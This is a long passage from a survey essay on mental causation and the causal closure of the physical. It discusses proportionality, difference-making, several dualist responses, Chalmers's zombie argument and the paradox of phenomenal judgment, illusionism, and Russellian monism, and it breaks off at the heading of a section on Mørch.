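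Yablo proposed that having a certain neural property is a way of being in pain, just as being scarlet is a way of being red. If a target's being scarlet is enough to cause an effect, it doesn't follow that its being red did nothing. By the same reasoning, P's being enough to cause the press doesn't show that M did nothing. If several firing patterns could have realised the subject's experience, and she would have pressed with any of them, the experience is a more proportional cause than the particular pattern that occurred. *Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship* (2025) defends this comparison between pain and colour.

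The comparison is weakest on how realisers differ from one another. Scarlet and crimson differ in hue and brightness, as do red and blue. But two neural states that realise the same pain might differ in how many cells fire or which chemicals carry signals between them, and pains don't differ from one another in those respects. Scarlet may at most be comparable to a more specific pain, such as a throbbing one, rather than to a neural state.

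Proportionality can also rule out a specific experience as the cause. Suppose the experimenter has told the subject to press for any red light, and the lamp is scarlet. Her experience of that exact shade is more specific than the press requires. By Yablo's standard, the cause is her seeing some shade of red, not the particular look of scarlet or the particular firing pattern.

Yablo's reply leaves closure true as a claim about sufficient causes, since the exact neural state is still sufficient for the press. But if only proportional causes are causes, as his bolder claim about Sophie suggests, then the exact neural state did not cause the press, and closure as a claim about causes is in doubt.

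### Causes as difference-makers

Menzies argues that a "sufficient cause" need not be a cause. No man who takes contraceptive pills becomes pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Similarly, given the conditions on the road, a car's shadow at one moment guarantees its shadow a moment later but does not cause it. If a sufficient cause is merely something that guarantees an effect under the laws of nature, then the argument uses "cause" in two senses, because closure concerns what guarantees physical effects, while the premise that experiences have physical effects concerns what causes them.

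In 2009 Christian List and Menzies proposed that causes make a difference. Roughly, a cause is present in the situation, its effect occurs in all the most similar situations where the cause is present, and the effect occurs in none of the most similar situations where the cause is absent. James Woodward has a related account, on which one thing causes another if someone could change the second by intervening on the first. An experimenter can change whether a subject presses by persuading her to decide otherwise. This also changes her neurons, but defenders of the approach allow that because nobody could change the decision while leaving all the neurons as they were.

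Suppose the subject decides to press, and certain neurons happen to fire 100 times a second (100 Hz). The table applies List and Menzies's rule to three versions of the case, which differ in what would have happened if the neurons had fired at 102 Hz instead.

| What else could have happened | Does firing at exactly 100 Hz make the difference? | Does the decision make the difference? |
|---|---|---|
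| At 102 Hz she would have made the same decision and pressed | No, because she would have pressed without it | Yes |
| At 102 Hz she would have made the same decision and not pressed | Yes | No, because she could easily have decided to press and not pressed |
| At any rate other than 100 Hz she would not have decided to press | Yes | Yes |

Kim expected the physical cause always to exclude the mental one, as it does in the second row. In the first row, the mental cause excludes the physical one. Menzies thinks most deliberate movements resemble the first row, because people reliably carry out their decisions even though their neurons never behave in exactly the same way twice. He concludes that some physical effects have no physical cause in the difference-making sense, and that closure in that sense is false.

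That conclusion depends on which physical candidates one considers. Firing at exactly 100 Hz doesn't make the difference in the first row, but firing somewhere between 95 and 105 Hz might, and that is just as much a physical property. Closure in the difference-making sense would then be true. The decision would still make the difference too, because the rule allows a decision and a physical property to do so together, as in the third row. So List and Menzies have a good answer to the exclusion principle but a weaker case against closure. Their argument doesn't affect closure as a claim about sufficient causes, or about earlier states and laws fixing later ones.

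Kim rejected the whole approach. Raatikainen shows that in 1993 Kim understood causes as conditions that suffice for their effects by law, but by 2007 he insisted that a cause must produce its effect through a continuous process, such as a flow of energy. Kim wrote that "agency requires the productive/generative conception of causation". On this conception, the fact that the subject would not have pressed without her decision isn't enough to make the decision a cause. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the view that fundamental physics contains no causes, and it is unclear why agency should depend on meeting it. A person who wants her decisions to matter presumably wants it to be true that she would have acted differently if she had decided differently.

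This reassurance is weaker for felt experience than for decisions. A physicalist can say that if the subject had not experienced red, her brain would have been different and she would not have pressed. A dualist has to consider a world in which her brain is the same and only the experience is missing, and closure implies that she still presses in that world.

### Kroedel's dualism

Kroedel argues that the dualist should not treat that world as the relevant one. When people ask what would have happened if something had been different, they consider the worlds most similar to ours in which it is different, and they avoid worlds that break important laws. On the view he calls super-nomological dualism, the laws that link brains to experiences are more important than ordinary laws of nature. To imagine the subject without her experience, one should therefore keep those laws and change her brain.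 Her neurons would then not have fired as they did, and she would not have pressed. If this kind of dependence is enough for causation, her non-physical experience causes the press.

The neurons cause the press too, so Kroedel must deal with exclusion. He points out that effects often have two simultaneous causes without being overdetermined. If a conviction requires a unanimous jury of two, each vote causes the defendant's imprisonment, but neither is enough on its own. To show that experience and brain can also share an effect, he uses the stock example in which "C-fibres" fire when someone has a headache and make a hand move towards an aspirin. If the headache had occurred without C-fibres firing, something else would have had to produce it, perhaps surgically implanted "X-fibres", and the operation might well have damaged the connections to the arm. So it is false that the hand would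 still have moved, and the movement is not overdetermined by the test Bennett uses.

One could object that a much smaller change would be enough, such as the same fibres firing at 102 Hz rather than 100. Kroedel answers that this depends on how finely one distinguishes events. If firing at 102 Hz counts as a different event while a slightly faster reach counts as the same movement, the movement would have occurred without the original firing. It would therefore not depend on that firing, so the neurons would not have caused it in the sense at issue. Kroedel admits that the example depends partly on empirical facts about what else could produce headaches.

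He therefore also argues that overdetermination of this kind would be harmless. Systematic firing squads are incredible because independent shots would have to coincide every time. If a law ties each experience to its brain state, there is no coincidence to explain. This is a good answer to one common reason for rejecting overdetermination, but not to the objection that the extra cause is unnecessary.

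The deeper difficulty is that dependence may not be enough for causation. Menzies describes a virus that gives a patient first a rash and then a fever. The rash does not cause the fever, even though it is tempting to say that without the rash there would have been no virus and so no fever. An epiphenomenalist thinks of experience as the rash and the brain state as the virus. Kroedel can point to a difference, because a virus comes before its rash, whereas on his view the experience occurs at the same time as the brain state. But he also accepts that if the brain state had occurred without the experience, the hand would still have moved. The epiphenomenalist agrees with him about all these physical events and disagrees only about whether the dependence counts as causation.

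Weak closure still holds, since every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. Strong closure fails because a non-physical experience is one of the causes of the press.

### Gibb's enabling events

*Defending Dualism* (Gibb 2015) answers the causal argument with Gibb's proposal that mental events are double preventers, which came up earlier as a reply to the argument from conservation laws. In the paper's example, Fred has pins and needles and wants to move his arm, though he also has a weaker desire to keep still. Neuron 1 fires and makes neuron 2 fire, which makes his arm move. The desire to keep still would have prevented this, but the desire to move stops it from doing so. Gibb calls the desire to move an enabling event rather than a cause.

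If this is right, the causal argument is invalid. The desire matters to the movement, every cause of the movement is physical, and nothing is overdetermined, yet the desire need not be physical. To be valid, the argument would need the further premise that an event can matter to a physical effect only by causing it.

*The Causal Closure Principle* (Gibb 2015) goes through eleven formulations of closure. If enablers aren't causes, the claim that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause is false, because all the causes of Fred's movement together were not enough without his desire to move. Montero's version survives because it concerns only events that have sufficient causes, but this also means that it doesn't apply to Fred's movement. Strong closure survives as well, because no non-physical event causes a physical one. A dualist who thinks that minds matter can thus accept strong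 closure, even though accepting it earlier seemed to concede everything to the physicalist. Only a principle that also banned non-physical enablers would exclude Gibb's view, and she doubts that anyone could find evidence for such a principle.

All this assumes that causes produce their effects through powers or some physical connection. If a cause is instead anything an effect depends on, Fred's desire does help cause the movement.

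If nothing had blocked the desire to keep still, it would have had to stop neuron 2 from firing, and a non-physical event would then have caused a physical change. Gibb replies that this never happens, because the earlier firing of neuron 0 causes both the firing of neuron 1 and the desire to move. Whenever the chain of firing begins, the desire to move is therefore present and prevents the desire to keep still from interrupting it. This resembles Tiehen's imaginary billiard table, where one ghostly substance always stops another from deflecting the ball.

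Gibb infers that scientists could never detect the desire's role, since they would find an unbroken chain of neurons. But an experimenter might detect it by breaking the chain, using an electrode to make neuron 1 fire without neuron 0. Neuron 1 might then fire without Fred having the desire to move. If he wanted to keep still, neuron 2 should fail to fire for no physical reason. Gibb could say that the electrode would produce the desire too, but the experimenter could ask Fred whether it had.

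*Emergent mental properties are not just double-preventers* raises a different problem. In some cases nothing would block a movement, so a mental event has nothing to prevent. If the subject in the button experiment has no wish to keep still, her experience of red has no enabling role, and the exclusion argument still applies to it.

### Saad's delegatory dualism

In *A dualist theory of experience*, Saad (2025) keeps non-physical experiences as full causes and gives up closure, but only where nobody could observe the difference. He distinguishes a brain state that merely guarantees a movement, in that the state and the laws together imply that the movement will occur, from one that guarantees the movement by causing it. He suggests that physicists are better placed to discover guarantees than to identify causes. A dualist can therefore grant that the subject's brain state guaranteed the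 press and hold that her experience caused it.

In one version of this idea, which Saad finds in work by Lowe and by Chiwook Won, the brain state and the experience cause the press together, and neither could have caused it alone. Saad prefers a version in which the experience pre-empts the brain state. Similarly, when a major and a sergeant both order their troops to advance, the troops advance because of the major's order, although the sergeant's would have been enough on its own.

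Two basic laws make up the theory. Each kind of experience has a causal profile, a set of effects that it is disposed to have in various circumstances. A physical property has a "default" profile, consisting of what it would do if no experience interfered. The laws are:

- If the causal profile of an experience is part of the default profile of a physical property, then whatever has the physical property also has the experience.
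- When this happens, the experience takes over the matching part of the causal work, and the physical property no longer does it.

Suppose, to oversimplify, that pain is disposed to cause wincing and nothing else. Someone enters a brain state that would by default cause wincing. By the first law, she then feels pain, and by the second, the pain rather than the brain state makes her wince. She winces exactly as she would have anyway, so a physiologist would see nothing unusual.

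Pautz had earlier described, without endorsing, a theory with only the first law. On that theory, experiences and brain states would both cause the wince, and everything an experience did would be overdetermined. Saad's second law removes the overdetermination. It also avoids the problem that two causes acting together should have a greater effect than one. Two rocks that hit a window together should strike it harder than one, but a rock that arrives too late shouldn't be expected to add to the force.

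On this view, physical laws seem to apply differently to conscious and unconscious systems, yet both behave as if they obeyed the same laws, which looks contrived to hide the influence of experience. Saad replies that he did not build this concealment into the theory. It follows from the matching of profiles, which he needs anyway to explain which brain states come with experiences. He also rejects the complaint that experiences would have to act on the laws themselves. Newton's first law stops applying to a body when an outside force acts on it, and nobody thinks that the force acts on the law.

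The second law is harder to defend. Saad concedes that it makes no testable difference between his theory and Pautz's, and he points out that epiphenomenalism and physicalism make the same predictions too. He is right that this alone does not refute any of them. But the law only determines which of two things, each sufficient for the wince, causes it. Someone who did not already think that overdetermination was a serious fault would have no reason to add the law. Saad thinks the most pressing objection to his view is the suspicion that this kind of pre-emption shares the faults of overdetermination, and he has left a full answer to later work.

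Weak closure is false on Saad's theory, because the wince has no sufficient physical cause acting at the time of the pain. He retains Observational Closure, the claim that no possible experiment of the kind done in physics or neuroscience would reveal a violation. His theory is also compatible with the version of closure that doesn't mention causes, on which earlier physical states and laws fix each physical event, provided that this version concerns only which events occur. The evidence from physiology and particle physics supports that version, so it doesn't count against his theory. To exclude the theory, a physicalist has to argue from simplicity or from a view about what causation is.

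The theory may partly explain the fit between feelings and behaviour that troubled James. A brain state that makes an animal withdraw from fire comes with an experience whose profile is also to cause withdrawal, and the first law explains the match. But Saad leaves open which experiences have which profiles. If pleasure had the profile of causing withdrawal, his laws would give burned animals pleasure, and they would pull away just as fast.

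## Property dualism and how we can report experience

Saad gave up closure so that experiences could still be causes. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers kept closure and was ready to accept, if he had to, that experiences have no physical effects. He was more troubled that people would then talk about their experiences for reasons unrelated to having them.

### The zombie argument

Chalmers's case against physicalism uses the idea of a zombie, an imaginary being that is an exact physical copy of a person but has no experience. The zombie copy of the subject in the button experiment takes in the red light, presses the button and says that she saw red, but there is nothing it is like to be her. Carroll points out in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* that zombies would cry over a broken heart, giggle with puppies and write books arguing that consciousness can't be physical,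 so they would not seem flat or mechanical.

Nobody in this debate thinks that zombies exist. The argument needs only their possibility:

1. There are experiences in our world.
2. A world physically identical to ours but without experience is logically possible.
3. So facts about experience are further facts, over and above the physical facts.
4. So physicalism is false.

Chalmers borrowed an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which God settles every physical fact and still has to decide whether anyone will feel anything. The argument would work equally well with a world in which physical copies of us have different experiences, such as seeing red where we see green.

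Chalmers argues that if all the physical facts could hold while the facts about experience did not, then the physical facts leave something out. This differs from Descartes's argument that his mind and body were different things because he could imagine his mind without his body. Descartes's inference is weak, because someone can also imagine that the morning star and the evening star are different, though both are Venus.

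The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Simulated birds that follow a few simple rules form flocks. This may surprise the programmer, but a world in which the birds made the same movements but formed no flock would make no sense. By contrast, a world with the same neurons and no experience seems to make sense, though functionalists deny it. According to Onof, in *Property Dualism, Epistemic Normativity and the Limits of Naturalism*, the most debated step is from the claim that zombies are conceivable to the claim that they are possible.

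Chalmers proposed psychophysical laws that tie experience to the brain, so on his view it does not come and go at random. These laws run in one direction, from physical processes to experiences.

### Why closure makes experience idle

The zombie argument doesn't mention closure. But if the argument succeeds and closure is also true, the same neural activity causes the subject to press the button in our world and in the zombie world, where she has no experience. Her experience therefore seems to contribute nothing to the press.

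David Lewis thought that anyone who believes in non-physical experience but denies that it is epiphenomenal has "to bet against the truth of physics". Baysan, who quotes him, replies that a dualist can instead reject closure or accept overdetermination. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*, epiphenomenalism is a last resort, which people adopt because every alternative looks worse.

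Chalmers didn't describe himself as an epiphenomenalist, because he thought nobody understood causation well enough to settle the matter. If causation were just regular succession, pain would cause people to pull their hands away, because pulling away regularly follows pain. He rejected that account, since the hair colours of identical twins also match regularly and neither causes the other. He took overdetermination seriously and was most drawn to Russellian monism.

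Whichever of these is right, he thought, experience is "explanatorily irrelevant" to behaviour. A complete explanation of the button press need not mention experience or imply that there is any. Memory is different, according to Chalmers, because the neural facts settle the facts about memory. An explanation in terms of neurons therefore covers memory without mentioning it, just as explaining a man's behaviour by his being male and unmarried covers his being a bachelor. On Chalmers's view, no list of neural facts covers the experience of red in this way.

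He also argued that giving up closure would not help. The neuroscientist John Eccles proposed that non-physical units called psychons act on the brain. Chalmers replied that one could describe how psychons affect neurons without saying that they feel anything, so the feeling would again be superfluous to the explanation. His point about explanation is fair, but it overlooks an advantage of interactionism. If psychons carry experience and help to produce speech, a brain without them will produce different speech. The subject's words could then be evidence that she has experiences, in a way they cannot be if her brain would have produced the same words without those experiences.

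### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

It is strange for experience to be irrelevant to explaining most behaviour, but nerve signals can explain why someone pulls a hand out of a flame, whatever the pain contributes. The irrelevance is harder to accept when people talk about experience itself. Chalmers distinguishes "That's red", which is about an object such as a lamp, from "I'm having a red sensation now", which is about an experience, and "Sensations are mysterious", which is about experience in general. When people reliably judge that something exists, its existence normally helps to explain their judgment, as astronomers believe in stars partly because there are stars. One would therefore expect a person's sensation of red to be part of the reason she says she has one.

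Chalmers found four claims that are hard to accept together:

1. The physical world is closed.
2. The physical facts settle what people judge about experience.
3. The physical facts do not settle the facts about experience.
4. We know that we have experiences.

The second claim depends on his definition of a "judgment" as whatever state leads a person to answer "yes" to a question, draw inferences and so on. Judgments in this sense are brain states or the functions that brain states perform. The first three claims then imply that experience does not help explain why anyone judges that they have it, which makes the fourth claim hard to understand. Chalmers called this the paradox of phenomenal judgment.

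Chalmers illustrated it with his own zombie twin, who spends his days typing chapters about the mystery of consciousness. The twin says he loves deep greens and purples, and argues that zombie materialists ignore the obvious. He is as sincere as Chalmers, but nearly all of his claims about his experience are wrong. Whatever explains the twin's typing also explains Chalmers's, because the same things happen in both brains.

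Interactionists avoid the paradox by denying the first claim, and many physicalists by denying the third. Chalmers accepted all four and tried to show that they are compatible.

### Knowledge, memory and reference

The most serious objection is that nobody could know about an experience that has no effects. If someone's belief that John is in the pool has no causal connection with John or the pool, she doesn't know that he is there, even if she is right. Similarly, an experience without effects plays no part in causing the belief that it is occurring. The zombie also forms the same belief by the same process, and its belief is baseless.

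Chalmers answered that people know their experiences by direct acquaintance, not through the experiences' effects. Having an experience is a person's evidence that she has it. The zombie's brain works in the same way, but the zombie lacks this evidence, so its belief that it has the experience is unjustified. Critics pointed out that the person would have held her belief even without the experience. Chalmers replied that evidence can support a belief even if the person would have held the belief without it.

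Chalmers had an independent reason for treating knowledge of one's own experience as special. Someone looking at a chair could be a brain in a vat with the same experiences and no chair in front of it. So a causal connection with chairs, however reliable, never makes her certain that there is a chair. But she can't describe a similar case in which everything seems the same and she has no experience, because her experience is part of how things seem. Chalmers inferred that her certainty about her experience must rest on something more direct than a causal connection. He accepted that people can still misjudge their experiences, for example when they are distracted.

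Chalmers had rejected reliable connections as a basis for certainty because nobody can be certain that the connection holds. The philosopher Tim Bayne argued that the same is true of acquaintance. The zombie, after all, is just as confident that it is acquainted with something. Chalmers can say that the zombie's confidence has no basis, but the subject could not demonstrate that difference to anyone else.

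Memory raises a separate problem. Remembering how last night's sunset looked seems to require a trace left by the experience, but an experience that causes nothing leaves no trace. Chalmers replied that the accompanying brain state does leave a trace, as does the belief the person formed at the time. If acquaintance with the experience justified that belief, a later belief derived from it can count as a memory. He was willing to call this "pseudo-remembering" if anyone insisted that real memory needs a causal link to the experience.

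Onof describes a case that challenges this reply. Lucy has seen colours all her life. Her double in another possible world has an identical physical history, but the double's visual experience was black and white until colour suddenly appeared while she was looking at a red rose. Someone later asks both women whether their experience changed at that moment. Both say no, since their brains are the same, but the double is wrong. Acquaintance distinguishes Lucy from a zombie but not from the double, because both women have experiences of red when they answer. Onof concludes that Lucy can't know that her experience stayed the same.

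A dualist can reply that the double breaks the psychophysical laws, and that Lucy need not rule her out any more than she needs to rule out being a brain in a vat. Onof thinks the cases differ because the brain-in-a-vat story has to reproduce everything other people would confirm about the world, whereas idle experiences could vary wildly without changing anyone's behaviour. The reply works only if Lucy has some reason to believe in stable laws.

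The objection about reference is easier to answer. Some philosophers hold that a word can refer only to something causally connected with its users. If so, "experience" could not refer to something that has no effects. Chalmers points out that "the largest star in the universe" refers to a particular star whether or not that star has ever affected anyone. A concept can refer to something simply because that thing fits it. But people can describe the largest star using words for things they have encountered, such as stars. Chalmers thinks nobody can describe experience in more basic terms, so here too he relies on acquaintance to connect the concept with its object.

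It is less clear what a zombie means by "I am conscious". Chalmers thinks the zombie speaks falsely, because it insists that it is talking about something beyond its abilities. An analysis by the philosopher Katalin Balog implies instead that the zombie Chalmers is right about consciousness. Chalmers objects that in a zombie world, at least, the zombie Dennett must be the one who is right. Dennett had argued that there is nothing to find beyond people's judgments about their experience.

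### Acquaintance and the spoken report

Suppose that acquaintance does justify the subject's belief that she sees red, and she says "I see red" into a microphone. Her brain moved her lips, and the same brain process moves the same lips in the zombie world. Acquaintance gave her evidence for her belief, but it did not affect the sound she made. Chalmers accepted that nobody else can be certain that he is conscious, and thought this was already well known.

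An epiphenomenalist can still treat reports as signs of experience. Low pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, so the barometer is a good guide to the weather even though it doesn't cause the storm. In the same way, a brain state could cause both the experience of red and the words "I see red". But people trust barometers because they have checked them against storms, whereas a researcher can check a report of experience only against further reports or other physical signs.

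Yetter-Chappell (2016) offers dualists a different defence in *There is No Paradox of Phenomenal Judgment*, arguing that the apparent paradox comes from combining dualism about experience with a physicalist view of the person who has it and how she thinks. A consistent dualist can say that the subject's thought about red is itself partly an experience. Her zombie counterpart would then share the brain activity that goes with the thought but not the thought itself, so there would be no reason to judge her and the zombie by the same standard. Chalmers suggested something similar, that experience might partly make up the content of beliefs about it.

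This is a good answer to the worry about knowledge, but it doesn't extend to speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if pains have no physical effects, then either they don't cause the belief that one is in pain, or that belief has no physical effects either. A dualist who accepts closure and holds that the belief is partly an experience has to say that the experiential part doesn't move her lips. Chalmers admitted that it would still be puzzling if experience were irrelevant to the sounds people make when they talk about it, and to the movements of his fingers as he typed.

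His book is an extreme example, because his zombie twin would write the same defence of acquaintance, word for word. If closure holds and experience is non-physical, acquaintance played no part in causing him to write that defence.

### Pauen on evidence for the laws

The barometer reply and the reply to Onof both rely on stable laws between brains and experiences. The philosopher Michael Pauen argued in papers from 2000 and 2006 that epiphenomenalists could never have evidence for such laws. They admit that experiences could logically vary while everything physical stayed the same, and say that the laws of nature prevent this. But if such a variation had no effects, neither experiment nor introspection would reveal it.

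Suppose one law always pairs a certain brain state with the experience of red, while a rival law pairs it with red on weekdays and green at weekends. The subject goes through the button experiment every day for a year. Her presses and words are the same under either law, so each result is equally probable under both. If she began by thinking the constant law nine times as likely as its rival, she should still think so after 365 trials.

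She would not notice the change on Saturday morning, because acquaintance with today's experience does not tell her what yesterday's was like. She would be acquainted with green, but her brain would be in the same state as on Friday, with the same stored information, so she would say that the lamp looked the same as ever.

It seems reasonable to reject a law that changes at weekends, since scientists prefer simple laws and this one is needlessly complicated. A physicist can also test a weekend law of gravity by dropping something on a Saturday, whereas the epiphenomenalist can appeal only to simplicity.

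Pauen's argument may also count against interactionism. An interactionist can imagine that on Saturdays green replaces red and takes over its effects, including making her say "red", and her reports would not reveal that swap either. But an epiphenomenalist is worse off in another respect, because her view predicts exactly the same behaviour as the hypothesis that other people have no experiences, whereas most interactionists expect a person without experiences to behave differently. Kleiner and Hartmann later proved a more general result about the data that researchers store.

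### Carroll's sealed box

Carroll calls any view that adds mental features to the world without changing physical behaviour "passive mentalism". He writes that, on such a view, a person is in effect a zombie carrying a sealed box labelled "mental stuff", and that her physical self can never look inside because what she learned would affect her behaviour.

Carroll then uses the zombie case against dualists. People take up dualism because introspection seems to reveal something that physics leaves out. But a zombie who introspected would report the same discovery and be wrong. Anyone who thinks zombies are possible should therefore conclude that introspection is unreliable on this point, though not necessarily in general, and so give up the main reason for being a dualist. He adds that the same arrangement of particles produces the sentence "I have conscious experience" in a purely physical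 world and in one with non-physical experience, so the sentence can't be evidence that experience is non-physical.

Carroll also reverses the zombie argument. If a purely physical kind of consciousness is conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible, then zombies are impossible, because a physical copy of a conscious person would be conscious too. He concedes that neither version is likely to persuade anyone who already holds the opposing view.

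The dualist's best reply is that experience is a datum to be explained, not a hypothesis. Chalmers contrasts it with alien spacecraft, which people suggest to explain lights in the sky and marks on the ground. If aircraft and pranksters explain these just as well, the reason for believing in the spacecraft disappears. But a complete physical account of people's claims about experience would not remove the reason for believing in experience, because nobody came to believe in it in order to explain those claims.

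If closure holds, Carroll's argument shows that a person's claim to have non-physical experience gives nobody else a reason to believe it. The argument doesn't refute someone who says that her evidence is the experience and not the claim. But evidence usually matters because it can change what a person concludes. If her experience vanished, her brain would weigh dualism against physicalism exactly as before, and she would publish the same conclusion. She may be justified in believing that conclusion, but its truth played no part in causing her to write it.

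### The meta-problem and illusionism

If closure holds, there should be a physical explanation of why people find consciousness so puzzling. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) made the search for this explanation a research programme. What he calls the "hard problem" is to explain why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to experience. The meta-problem is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. Its data are "problem reports", such as "It is hard to see how consciousness could be physical" or "Someone else might see red where I see green". Because these reports are behaviour, Chalmers counts the meta-problem among the "easy" problems, which scientists can solve by finding a mechanism that performs the relevant function.

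Chalmers had sketched a possible mechanism for reports of experience in his earlier book. He described a machine that can see and can answer questions about what it sees, but has no access to the details of its own circuits, since an efficient design wouldn't need it. If the machine reports a red tricycle and someone asks how it knows the tricycle is red, it can only answer that the tricycle looks red, not that sensors 78 to 84 are active. If it can also reflect, it may begin to wonder why red looks the way it does, and how circuits could account for that. Chalmers warned that this was speculation, but the sketch makes it easier to believe that an ordinary mechanism could produce talk of mysterious experience.

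Illusionists think that such an explanation would be enough. Illusionism, a name the philosopher Keith Frankish gave it, is the view that consciousness is, or involves, a kind of introspective illusion. Chalmers thinks that the best arguments for it are debunking arguments, which in outline go as follows:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about experience that does not depend on experience.
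2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about experience are not justified.

Atheists reason similarly when they explain belief in God by people's need for comfort and community. The argument is especially difficult for a dualist who accepts closure, because closure commits her to something close to the first premise. An identity theorist can reject that premise. If the experience of red is a pattern of activity in the cortex, then an explanation of the subject's belief that includes this activity refers to her experience under another name. The dualist has to reject the second premise, and she does so by appealing to acquaintance.

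Chalmers rejects illusionism but takes it seriously, and has said that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist. Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, argues that nothing would be left to explain once scientists had explained all our intuitions about experience. Anyone who disagrees has to say what could still justify confidence in experience at that point, which Frankish calls the hard meta-problem. He expects an answer to need substantial metaphysical claims. A dualist who answers that she needs only to look at something red must add a theory of acquaintance to explain why looking gives her something that a zombie lacks.

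Physicalists who are not illusionists often suggest that people think about experience with two sets of concepts, physical and experiential, and that the gap between the concepts makes it seem that there are two things. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, agrees that explaining the intuitions is the key to the subject, but thinks the appeal to two sets of concepts was always an implausible way to explain them.

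White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that work on the meta-problem will help with the hard problem, because each of the main positions can offer an account of problem reports and nobody can tell which is correct. Suppose neuroscientists traced every step that leads a person to say "Consciousness can't be physical". If closure holds, an illusionist, an identity theorist and a dualist could all accept the same description of those steps. The illusionist would say that the steps produce an illusion, the identity theorist that some of them are the experience, and the dualist that some of them come with an experience that has no effect on the rest.

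The diagram could still count against particular theories of consciousness. Chalmers has proposed that a theory's explanation of consciousness should cohere with its explanation of what people say about consciousness. Suppose a theory ties the experience of red to activity in one part of the brain, and neuroscientists find that this part has no influence on whether anyone says "I see red". The theory would be consistent with physics, but people's reports of seeing red could be right only by a remarkable coincidence.

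## Experience as the intrinsic nature of matter in Russellian monism

Property dualists who accept closure treat experience as something additional to the physical causes of behaviour, which leaves it no role in causing behaviour. Russellian monists instead make experience part of those causes by holding that it is the intrinsic nature of the matter involved. Their proposal adds to the physical description of the world without revising any of it.

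### Russell and Eddington on structure

Russell (1927), in *The Analysis of Matter*, argued that physicists know matter only through its mathematical structure. Things with negative charge, for example, repel one another and attract things with positive charge. Repulsion is a force, a force accelerates a mass, and mass is resistance to acceleration. These definitions cover only what one thing does to another. Goff (2023), in *Science vs. Scientism in Consciousness Research*, concludes that, for all physicists can tell, fundamental reality could be anything with the right structure. Russell thought that people know their own perceptions less abstractly than they know the rest of the physical world.

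The astronomer Arthur Eddington reached a similar view by thinking about measurement. In *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), he used the example of an elephant. Exact science records its bulk as caliper readings and its grey colour as light-meter readings, until only a list of numbers remains. In a 1929 lecture quoted by Today in Science History, he called whatever the symbols of physics stand for a "background" and added, "It is to this background that our own personality and consciousness belong."

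Scholars disagree about whether Russell ever held the view that now bears his name. In its modern form, the argument for it uses a distinction between two kinds of property. A dispositional property, such as fragility, consists in what a thing would do in certain circumstances. A categorical property is what the thing is like in itself, such as whatever it is about a glass that makes it fragile. Mørch, in *Does Dispositionalism Entail Panpsychism?*, summarises the argument roughly as follows:

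1. All or most physical properties are dispositional.
2. Dispositions need categorical grounds.
3. The only categorical properties we know are the felt qualities of experience.
4. So we can suppose that felt qualities are the grounds of physical properties.

Goff and the philosopher Galen Strawson are panpsychists, who think that at least some fundamental physical things, such as electrons, have very simple experiences. Chalmers also takes seriously a more cautious version, in which the grounds are "protophenomenal". Alter and Coleman quote his definition in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*: there is nothing it is like to have a single protophenomenal property, but many of them in the right arrangement make up an experience.

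The argument's second step is open to doubt. The physicist Max Tegmark holds that physical reality is nothing more than its mathematical structure, and some philosophers think that dispositions need no grounds. The third step is weaker than it looks, because the fact that people know of no other categorical properties is hardly evidence that there are none. At most, the argument makes experience a candidate for the inner nature of matter.

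### What causes the button press

In the button experiment, charged atoms cross the membranes of the subject's neurons, a muscle contracts and her finger presses the button. A Russellian monist accepts this account and agrees that the state of her brain, as physicists would describe it, is sufficient for the press. But the monist adds that the charges and masses in that description have an intrinsic nature, and that in part of her brain these intrinsic natures together make up her experience of red. Her experience is therefore the intrinsic nature of the physical cause, and the press has no second cause.

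Goff used this point against the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who had objected that panpsychism conflicts with particle physics. He replied that she treated consciousness as another property of electrons alongside mass, spin and charge, whereas he takes it to underlie those properties, which leaves the Standard Model unchanged. He compared her to a biologist who doubts that the quantum wave function exists because it never comes up in cell biology. The comparison makes his view look stronger than it is, because chemists can use wave functions to calculate how the molecules in a cell will bond, but nobody can calculate anything from the inner nature of charge.

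### Howell's swapped qualities

In *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, Howell (2014) accepts for the sake of argument that experience grounds physical properties, and asks whether the way it feels then makes any difference. He imagines three worlds. In the first, the felt quality of red grounds negative charge. In the second, the laws are different, so the felt quality of green grounds negative charge and that of red grounds a kind of spin. In the third, red and green obey the same laws, and either can ground negative charge.

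Red feels the same in the first two worlds but has different effects. In the third world, red and green feel different but have the same effects. Howell infers that the property grounding negative charge has two separable aspects, how it feels and what it is disposed to do. Only the second is needed to account for physical events, so the feel contributes nothing of its own, just as a brick's redness plays no part in its breaking a window.

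Someone might object that Barack Obama had the powers of a president even though Mitt Romney could have had them instead. Howell agrees that Obama had them, but not simply by being Obama, since he would still have been Obama if he had lost the election.

Alter and Coleman reply that what happens in worlds with other laws doesn't settle what causes what in this one. Striking a match lights it, even if there could have been laws under which it stayed cold. Likewise, if red grounds negative charge under the actual laws, it contributes to whatever negative charge does. Baysan (2024), in *Does Panpsychism Explain Mental Causation?*, finds this plausible but points out that a dualist can say something similar. If contingent laws are enough for an inner nature to have effects, experiences might also have effects through contingent laws linking neurons to them.

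The two views still differ. Neurons would keep everything that makes them fire if the dualist's experience disappeared. But for the Russellian monist, experience is the inner nature of the matter that has the charge, so if it disappeared and nothing replaced it, nothing would be left to have the charge. Experience therefore has a role in the existence of the physical cause, which epiphenomenalism doesn't give it. However, something that felt different, or had no feel at all, could have filled that role equally well.

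Even if particles' experiences have physical effects, a person's experiences might not. Baysan notes that an electron's experience might help it repel another electron without the subject's experience of red helping to move her finger. Many Russellian monists say that particles' experiences constitute hers, and that hers inherits their effects. Baysan objects that it would inherit effects on particles, whereas the effect to be explained is a button press. A Russellian monist could answer that the press is just many particles moving. It is harder to explain how particles' experiences combine into a visual experience of a red lamp, which philosophers call the combination problem. Until that problem is solved, Russellian monists have not shown that her experience inherits any effects.

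### Mørch's phenomenal powers

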